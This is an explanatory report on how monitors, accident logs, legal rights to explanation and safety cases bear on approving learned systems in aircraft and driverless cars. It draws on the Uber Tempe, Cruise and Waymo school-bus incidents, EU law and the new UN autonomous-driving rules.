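A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second it needs 71 metres. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle by radar can therefore hand over control while there is still enough room to stop. Engineers can check this rule for every permitted speed, even if the steering network remains opaque.

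Braking is a safe response on the ground, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. A landing system could hand over to a simple controller that climbs away for another attempt, provided the aircraft has enough fuel, a clear path and working engines. The more the safe response depends on the circumstances, the more complicated this controller becomes and the harder it is to verify.

### How far monitors can replace explanations

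Rushby suggested that separate checks during operation might control opaque behaviour. This is attractive in the taxiing example because the safety argument then depends on the radar, the braking rule and the brakes, which engineers already know how to assess, rather than on understanding the network. Similarly, EASA (2026) says that a software tool an organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

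The strength of the argument can be calculated. Let p be the rate at which the learned system creates a dangerous situation, m the share of these situations that the monitor misses, and f the share of handovers in which the simple controller fails. The rate of dangerous outcomes is then

p × (m + (1 − m) × f)

If the learned system creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and the controller each fail once in 1,000 times, there will be about one dangerous outcome in 5 million hours. That is 500 times better than the learned system alone. To reach one in a billion hours, the monitor and controller together could fail only about once in 100,000 dangerous situations. Demonstrating this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 such situations without a failure. The tests would also need a realistic mix of dangers, because a monitor that works for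 stationary vehicles may miss a tow bar.

False alarms also limit how useful monitors are. If the monitor interrupts without cause once every 100 hours, there will be 100 false alarms for every real danger. Crews who often have to brake for no reason may switch the system off, and an unnecessary stop can itself be dangerous.

A monitor also needs a condition it can check. "Keep 35 metres from any obstacle" is clear, but no rule that simple separates good diversion advice from bad. The recommended airport may be open and within range, with a long enough runway, and still be a poor choice for this passenger. A monitor can reject impossible recommendations, but the pilot still has to judge among the possible ones, and she needs reasons to do so.

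The errors a monitor can catch depend on where it gets its information. A network that locates the runway in camera images might rely on the approach lights, and so place the runway wrongly at an airport where builders have moved them. If the image is within the permitted range, the estimate changes smoothly and the network's confidence is high, monitors that use only the camera and the network could miss the error. Comparing the estimate with satellite positioning and a map of the runway would catch it, even if nobody knew about the lights. An explanation of the network's estimate during an ordinary landing might expose the problem before the system enters service, and would show engineers what to correct.

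Monitors therefore replace explanations best when the aim is to control a known danger. They help much less with repair, because a warning that the output jumped by 200 metres doesn't identify the cause. EASA counts monitors' results as part of the information users should have, not as an alternative to explanations. It keeps a separate set of measures for the risk that remains when a system can't be explained well enough. Accepting that some systems can't be is realistic, but it means an applicant with a weak explanation should have to show correspondingly strong protection elsewhere.

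### What it would take to show that explanations help pilots

The objectives for users rest on the assumption that an explanation helps the user make better decisions. EASA names trust as one benefit, along with anticipating and understanding what the system does. Trust is only useful when the system deserves it. EASA notes that an explanation that reveals a malfunction should lower the user's trust. EASA's 2026 conference paper warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

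A trial therefore has to separate cases where the system is right from cases where it is wrong. Suppose pilots receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One group gets only the recommendations, and another also gets explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation always finds the right answer.

| Invented result | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
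|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 765 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct decisions in total | 825 | 885 |

The explanations improve overall accuracy, but they also raise the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 40 to 70 per cent, which is over-reliance. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 535 units to 745. A regulator who saw only the overall accuracy would then approve a change that made flying more dangerous.

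EASA's requirement of relevance can be tested in practice. If users can apply an explanation to judge whether a decision is appropriate, they should accept fewer wrong recommendations with it than without it. An explanation that makes them accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, is persuasive but fails this test.

Such a trial needs about 42 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 40 to 70 per cent, if the decisions are independent. Detecting a change from 40 to 50 per cent takes about 390 in each group. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 times would have to make about 390,000 recommendations to produce that many errors, so the experimenters have to plant them. Pilots who meet an error every ten minutes will probably be more suspicious than those who haven't met one in years, so the trial may understate over-reliance in service.

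The comparison group also matters, because a company might show that its explanations work better than a bare recommendation when better training or a simple warning that the weather report is old would have worked as well. AVweb describes a product that a trial could test, a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI by Kairós Aeroespacial. It helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and its makers say that crews will be able to trace its reasoning. A fair trial would give one group the full system, another the same options without the reasoning, and a third only the warnings about uncertainty, then compare how often each group made a mistake by following the system.

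## Explaining a decision after an accident or a complaint

After a crash, an investigator works backwards from one outcome to find out what information the system had, how it used that information, and what the company should change. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected transport accidents in this way, looking for probable causes without assigning blame. Someone denied a loan by an automated system also wants the reasons for one decision, but mainly to judge whether to challenge it.

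### What the recordings have to contain

Ordinary cars already record a little. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes a Volvo whose standard modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact. To explain what a driving system did, an investigator needs much more:

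- the data from the cameras, radar and laser scanners
- the intermediate outputs, meaning what the software took each object for, where it expected the object to go and what it planned to do
- the version of the software and the map
- the commands to the brakes and steering, and the car's response
- the actions of any people involved, including staff who advise the car remotely

Most of the data needed to explain a decision after an accident belongs to the company under investigation. In the Tempe case, the car was a Volvo driven by software from the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber supplied its data, and investigators compared them with the Volvo's own records. The two sources matched on how the car had moved, but the Volvo had not recorded how Uber's software classified objects, so investigators had no second record to check that part against.

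With the sensor data and the right software version, engineers can replay the event. If the software produces the same outputs as before, they can run a counterfactual test by changing one thing, such as a braking limit, and replaying the event again. But if the replayed car brakes earlier than the real one did, its cameras would have been in a different place, and the recording no longer shows what they would have picked up. The engineers then need a simulator and have to assume how any pedestrians would have moved.

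Reconstructing the sequence of events is easier than finding a cause inside a learned model. A log may show that the software labelled a person as a bicycle and planned no braking. If a programmer wrote the rule that leads from the label to the plan, the investigator can read it. But if a neural network produced the label, the log does not show what in the sensor data led to it. To find out, the investigator would have to experiment on the network, for example by removing the bicycle from a simulated scene, or use an explanation method whose accuracy is uncertain.

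### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her, but the NTSB found that it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
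|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

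Two design choices account for most of the wrong path predictions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, and without them it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed the usual goal for that kind of object, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along their lane. If the software had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown her moving across the road, even with the wrong label.

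With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because it expected false alarms and did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the software checked whether it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, and found that it could not. In that case, the design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, rather than hard braking to make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

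The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. With 2.6 seconds left, the car was nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its limits, so a correct prediction then would have been enough to prevent the collision. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, assuming the brakes reached that deceleration at once.

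The NTSB nevertheless gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone. The contributing factors the NTSB lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

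Several of Uber's decisions before the crash had removed protection. In late 2017 the company went from two operators per car to one. It had video of its operators at work, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the footage of the operator in the crash. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so this result may be optimistic.

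Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, so the car might well have passed a track test with an easily recognised dummy. The fault appeared when the software kept changing the person's label. A better test would have deliberately changed the label to check whether the software still predicted the crossing.

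Investigators found this fault using logs and knowledge of the design, without any method for explaining neural networks. The NTSB treated misclassification as expected in an experimental system and asked what else protected the pedestrian when it happened. Following similar reasoning, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and stop holding back emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

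### A car that moved after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation of its dealings with regulators, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's engineers examined the car's detections, predictions and plans frame by frame. They found that just before the impact the woman was so low and close that the relevant laser scanners picked up only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, for which its rule was to pull over. A frontal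 impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. It abandoned the manoeuvre only when one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, which it registered as a malfunction.

Classification, which was important in Tempe, played no part in this second movement. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed the car's response while the position was wrong. The engineers also found no hardware or software fault. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points instead to design shortcomings, which are the subject of ISO 21448.

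Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before this crash, the first in which they injured a pedestrian, so their driving record could not show what they would do after one. Some employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. Testers could have put a dummy on the ground against the front bumper and checked whether the car stayed where it was, without having to imagine a second car throwing someone into the road. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles, as NHTSA describes it, covers much the same situation, a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

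People can also use the logs to judge the first impact, provided they agree on a standard. Exponent reasoned that a human driver needs at least 1.1 seconds to react, and the woman landed in the car's lane only 0.78 seconds before it hit her. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have avoided contact. The car sent one about half a second later. Koopman objects that Exponent switches between standards, excusing the late braking because a human could not have done better, while accepting earlier behaviour that suits only a machine with near-perfect foresight.

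That earlier behaviour occurred during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was walking across the car's lane. The car sped up by 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, and a tester counting collisions would have marked it as a success. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the prediction explains the acceleration without justifying it. The higher speed also left less time when she came back. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the other car that could have been used to foresee their collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own route.

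Cruise commissioned the published analysis and redacted parts of it, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light. Cruise's first briefings of regulators were worse, and they show that a complete recording is of little use to a regulator if nobody points out the relevant part. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, but the company's representatives did not mention it. They only played a video, or tried to, and in several meetings the connection was poor. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

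### School buses in Austin

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did wait for remote advice, but the advice was wrong.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, because its cars had broken this law at least 19 times that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The most informative official inquiry so far is the NTSB's, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026, a month after the recall.

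The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past. The bus had its own cameras, so investigators did not have to rely entirely on Waymo's recordings.

The question and the reply give the immediate reason for this violation, and no explanation method was needed to find it. They leave open why the software had to ask, what the agent could see, and whether a car should act on an answer that contradicts its own sensors, and they don't explain the earlier incidents. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving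 Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators have added an incident from 25 March.

Testing had missed problems twice, first before the cars encountered Austin's buses and again before the recall update went out. In the January case, a test of the driving software alone could have counted the car's stop and its question as correct, so tests should include the agents too. If the fleet sent them 200 such questions a day and they answered one in 1,000 wrongly, a car somewhere in the fleet would get a wrong answer every five days on average.

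Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the roughly two dozen incidents up to January involved a collision, and that Waymo says it is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That comparison may be right, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, but it does not justify the decision to pass the bus, because the law requires every driver to stop.

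### What a refused applicant can ask for

European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

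Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The organisation that controls the use of her data must provide this information. Companies cannot always avoid this duty by having an employee sign the refusal. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

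In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

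The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 600. An applicant scores 570, and the lender tells her that one missed payment took off 50 points and that she would have passed without it. An authority can check this explanation by running the model again without the missed payment.

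Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets, but the Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself whether they justify withholding information. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. This requirement is incompatible with an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk. It also lets an authority examine details that would mean little to the applicant and check whether the explanation is true.

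### The separate right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right, which covers some decisions that a person makes with a system's help.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation controlling the personal data | The organisation using the AI system |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with effects of that kind that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
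| What it must explain | The logic involved, the significance and the expected consequences | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them case by case | No procedure of its own, but other EU or national law may restrict the right |

The high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on some public benefits. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, so it matters most when a bank employee makes the final decision and a score is only one of the things they consider. Driverless cars are not among the listed uses, so a pedestrian injured by one could not rely on Article 86.

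The GDPR rights have applied since May 2018. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments postpone the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. An applicant who needs an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

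### Enough for the applicant, too little for the engineer

An explanation can satisfy Article 15 and still leave a serious fault in place. Suppose the applicant with 570 points never missed a payment, but the lender's database lists one against her that belongs to someone with the same name. The lender's explanation is true, since the recorded missed payment did lower her score, and she can use it to get her record corrected. An engineer would have to find out how the error happened and how many other records have it. If it affects one in 500 of 100,000 applicants, 200 people have a wrong score. If only 2 per cent of them ask for an explanation, the lender hears from four, probably too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

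Conversely, an explanation can help engineers but not the people affected by a decision. Uber's engineers learned what to repair from the table of changing labels from Tempe and the rule about discarding positions. A similar record of a credit decision, with every weight and intermediate score, could be just as useful to the lender's engineers, but it would fail the Court's test because the applicant could not understand it. A technical cause also leaves out much of what people affected by a decision want to know. The discarded positions explain why Uber's software failed to predict the woman's path, but not why the company relied on a single operator to make up for such failures.

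Both kinds of explanation depend on keeping the exact inputs and the software version. If a lender updates its model every month and keeps only the latest one, it might tell an applicant in June that a missed payment led to her refusal in March, even though the March model rejected her for a different reason. The explanation would be clear but false, and an engineer who replayed the case would be repairing the wrong model.

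## The safety case and the approval of self-driving vehicles

An authority that approves a driverless car has to judge decisions the car has not yet made. The company can supply crash records, scenario results and explanations, but these have no common unit, so nobody can say how many test runs make up for a doubtful explanation. A safety case organises the evidence by stating what each item is meant to show and what could still be wrong.

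### Claims, evidence and doubts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three basic parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is a test result, record or proof that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, for example that a car which stopped for a dummy in 50 varied tests will also stop for people. Engineers start with a top claim about the whole system and split it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

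Most arguments also rely on unproven statements, called assumptions. In the dummy test, engineers assume that the dummy reflects radar about as well as a person does. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. For example, the radar may have detected the metal platform under the dummy and would miss a person. Engineers can respond to a defeater by running a new test, changing the design, narrowing the claim, or recording that the doubt remains.

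### A small safety case for the braking car

Suppose a company wants to run its car without a driver on city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in dry weather. Its top claim is that, in these conditions, the car will injure pedestrians no more often than a careful and competent driver would. The argument could rest on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases injured pedestrians less often than the limit allows | Mileage and crash records | The new release is no worse, and the streets are similar |
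| The new release brakes in every hazardous situation on the company's list | Scenario results from simulation and a track | Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones |
| If the detector loses a pedestrian ahead, the car still brakes in time | Tests of a separate radar monitor | The radar works where the detector fails |
| The detector responds to people and not to their surroundings | Explanations from a method that has found planted faults | The method also works on the version in the car |
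| The car stops safely if rain or darkness sets in | Tests at the edge of the permitted conditions | The car recognises the change early enough |

Each item of evidence supports only the claim in its row. Crash records show how often crashes happened, but with older software. Scenario results cover the new software, but they don't give a crash rate because the company chose the situations. The explanation result gives reason to expect the detector to work at untested crossings, but it doesn't show whether the car brakes soon enough.

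The argument needs all five sub-claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she can be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true. Adding evidence for the strongest sub-claim does little to raise that figure.

### How one doubt reaches the top claim

Many car radars filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and manhole covers. The monitor might therefore ignore people who are standing still, which would be a defeater for the third sub-claim.

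Suppose a company reports that its detector loses a pedestrian in the car's path once in 100,000 miles, and that its radar misses one in 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path. If these failures are independent, both systems miss the same person once in 100 million miles. But if a fifth of the people the detector loses are standing still, and the radar misses everyone who is standing still, both fail about once in 500,000 miles. The risk is then 200 times what the company calculated, even though each test result it reported was accurate.

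Before anyone raised this doubt, an assessor might have been 95 per cent confident in the top claim. If she now thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the radar ignores stationary people, and that the top claim would then be false, her confidence falls to 0.7 × 95, or about 67 per cent. A one-day track test with a stationary dummy and the detector switched off could show whether the radar does ignore them, but more tests with walking dummies would not.

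The car was just as dangerous before someone raised the doubt. The original figure of 95 per cent was too high, but nobody could tell from the safety case, because it contains only the defeaters that somebody thought of.

### York's guidance for components and whole systems

Researchers at the University of York have published two sets of guidance on building such arguments. AMLAS, the source of the pedestrian requirements that SMIRK's developers borrowed, covers a single machine-learned component. It has six stages:

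1. Define the component's job and its part in the system's safety.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Collect data that represent the conditions of use.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in doing so.
5. Verify the model on data the developers did not use for training.
6. Install it in the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

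At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fill in a template for the part of the argument that the evidence supports. The completed templates together form a safety case for the component. This safety case shows only that the detector meets its requirements, which may have been the wrong ones for the car.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. Engineers following SACE first define where and how the car will operate, then identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept" that specifies how the car must behave to control them. For the braking car, the concept might require that it never drive too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover. The engineers break the concept down into requirements for the car's subsystems. At each level, they must either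 provide evidence that a requirement is met or pass it down to a more detailed level. When they reach the requirements for the detector, they use AMLAS.

SACE is stricter than a list of tests in two ways. It requires a separate argument that the car stays safe outside its intended conditions, including when a person takes over. It also marks points where engineers must justify trusting a document that the rest of the argument relies on. For example, if they list 40 hazardous scenarios and show that the car handles them all, they must also argue that the list is complete enough.

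SACE is well organised, but nobody has yet measured its effect on accidents. It covers only the work done before a system enters service, and it leaves others to define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues explain that the tolerable level of risk may differ between an autonomous system and an equivalent conventional one, so comparing the two directly may not settle whether the autonomous system is safe enough. They revised the guidance on verification in July 2026, four years after the first edition, but still leave fuller examples to planned case studies.

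### From a model's errors to a car's risk

The requirements for a detector usually include an error rate, and the safety case has to show how that rate relates to the risk of people getting hurt. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of that risk. Suppose testers run two detectors on 10,000 pictures, 200 of which show a person in the car's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 50 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
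| False alarms | 0 of 9,800 | 198 of 9,800 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 98% |

Detector A is more accurate but misses a quarter of the people. Detector B would make the car brake unnecessarily far more often, which is also dangerous. A company that compared only accuracy would choose A.

Even the share of people missed isn't a crash rate. A missed person comes to harm only if the detector keeps missing them until it is too late to brake and nothing else prevents the collision. For each type of situation s, let e be the number of encounters per mile, m the chance that the detector misses the person until too late, and b the chance that nothing else helps. Then

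collisions per mile = Σ eₛ × mₛ × bₛ

The table applies this to two invented situations.

| Situation | e | m | b | Collisions per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in plain view | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Child half hidden by a van | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

This detector finds more than 99.99 per cent of people in time, but nearly all the collisions involve hidden children, who account for one encounter in 1,000. Halving its errors with hidden children would therefore almost halve the number of collisions, whereas halving its errors with adults would reduce it by about 1 per cent.

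Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the other direction, from an acceptable risk to an acceptable error rate. His example is a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera pictures, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. The system's safety analysis allows it to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. It misses one when the network fails in seven or more pictures, so if the network misses the sign in a share p of pictures, and the failures are independent, the probability is

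P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. With p at 10 per cent, the system misses about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the limit. The network could miss the sign in 12.4 per cent of pictures before the system exceeded that limit. A network that looks mediocre can therefore be good enough, because the software gives it 12 chances to detect the sign and the safety analysis allows so many misses because the pilots are also watching for it.

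The weak point is the assumption that the network's errors on different pictures are independent. Successive pictures of the same sign are nearly identical, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in 90 per cent of pictures, but it does slightly better on the rest, so its average error rate is still 10 per cent. The system then misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. A test on single pictures in random order would give the same 10 per cent whether or not the errors were independent.

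Pai acknowledges that real pictures violate the assumption. He defends the formula as a way to set requirements, and insists that engineers verify the system on real sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that meeting the 10 per cent target proves little and that most of the work is still to be done. For 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and says that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

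### What the United Nations adopted

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum is part of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, though its members include China, Japan and the United States. The rules come in two versions with much the same content because the countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of the other treaty, including the United States, which decide how much of it to write into their own laws.

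Neither version covers driver assistance, where a person still has to watch the road, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation 185 applies to most other kinds of vehicle, from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries.

The framework has four main parts:

- **An audit of the company.** The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the staff, procedures and records with which it controls risk from design to retirement.
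- **A safety case.** The company must argue, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Tests.** These take place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and the company has to show that its simulators are credible.
- **Monitoring in service.** The company must follow and report how its cars perform on the road, and each car must store safety-relevant data.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's session reports, records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This is sensible because nobody can list the technology's failures in advance, and a company could train its software to pass a fixed test with one dummy at one speed. But the approach also leaves much of the judgement to the official who reads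 the safety case.

The audit and the monitoring fill gaps in the safety argument for the braking car. The car's mileage came from earlier releases, so the authority needs a reason to trust the company's process for approving new ones. The audit is meant to provide that reason. Monitoring can show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the car is in service, for instance after a city repaints its crossings or the company changes its radar supplier.

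### The careful and competent driver

The rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they don't define this standard numerically. UNECE's experts are writing guidance on how to apply it. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determine the benchmark and allow for national differences. They may compare the car with a model of a driver or with a set of behaviours expected of one. Under the proposal, no approach counts as better than another.

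The choice of benchmark can decide whether a driverless car passes. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of a car near a school. A model driver travelling at 17 mph, who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs nearly 12 metres to stop and would hit the child. A driverless car that also hit the child, but at a lower speed, would pass the comparison. But a careful driver might have slowed to 10 mph near the school and could then have stopped in about 6 metres. If the company had listed "slows down near children" as an expected behaviour, the same driverless car would fail.

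Manufacturers can also use crash data from the driving population. According to the proposal, such data need to be selected and interpreted properly, as the disputes over Waymo's human benchmark show. An authority could sensibly ask for both kinds of comparison and treat a car that passes only one as unproven.

### Whether the rules are in force, and whether they require explanations

Regulation 185 will become law on or about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. A country can also give notice that it will not apply the regulation when it takes effect. Nobody can obtain an approval under the regulation before then. WAM reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving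 cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which matches the treaty notice for Regulation 185.

The global technical regulation, by contrast, has no direct force in any country, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The forum's vote is enough to establish it, and each signatory is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it. A signatory that decides against this has to explain why in writing.

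The main requirements don't include a duty to explain individual decisions. NHTSA's outline of the draft covers how the car drives, how it interacts with its users, the management system, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring. WAM's longer account of the adopted rules adds data storage. An outline can omit a clause, but a general duty to explain each decision would be such a major obligation that it would be surprising if neither account mentioned it.

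A safety case can still use explanations as evidence. If the company claims that its detector responds to people and not to painted stripes, the authority can ask for evidence, and a tested explanation method might supply it. But the company chooses its own argument, so it could leave that claim out and rely instead on more test scenarios and a better monitor.

### Approval before sale or certification by the maker

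Under type approval, a government authority examines a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and demand a recall if they don't.

| | Type approval | Self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car meets the rules | A government authority | The manufacturer |
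| When the regulator usually examines the evidence | Before sale | After a crash, a complaint or a spot check |
| Main danger | The authority approves an argument it can't properly judge | The public is exposed before anyone outside has checked |

Type approval offers better protection only if the authority understands the safety case. That understanding matters more under Regulation 185 because other countries accept the authority's approval. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that accept an approval, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the country that grants it. If 40 countries rely on an approval from the least demanding authority among them, that authority's standard applies in all 40. Europe has some experience because European Union rules on automated driving already require a safety management system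 and reports from cars in use.

Self-certification lets companies introduce improvements sooner, and a recall can correct a fault across a fleet, as software recalls by Waymo and Cruise have shown. But the regulator depends on hearing about the fault. The US Department of Transportation is seeking to renew its incident reporting rules while reducing the burden on companies and focusing on safety-critical information. Little would be lost if companies no longer had to report scrapes in car parks, but losing reports of near misses would be more serious, because a regulator that did not approve the car beforehand has few other early signs of trouble.

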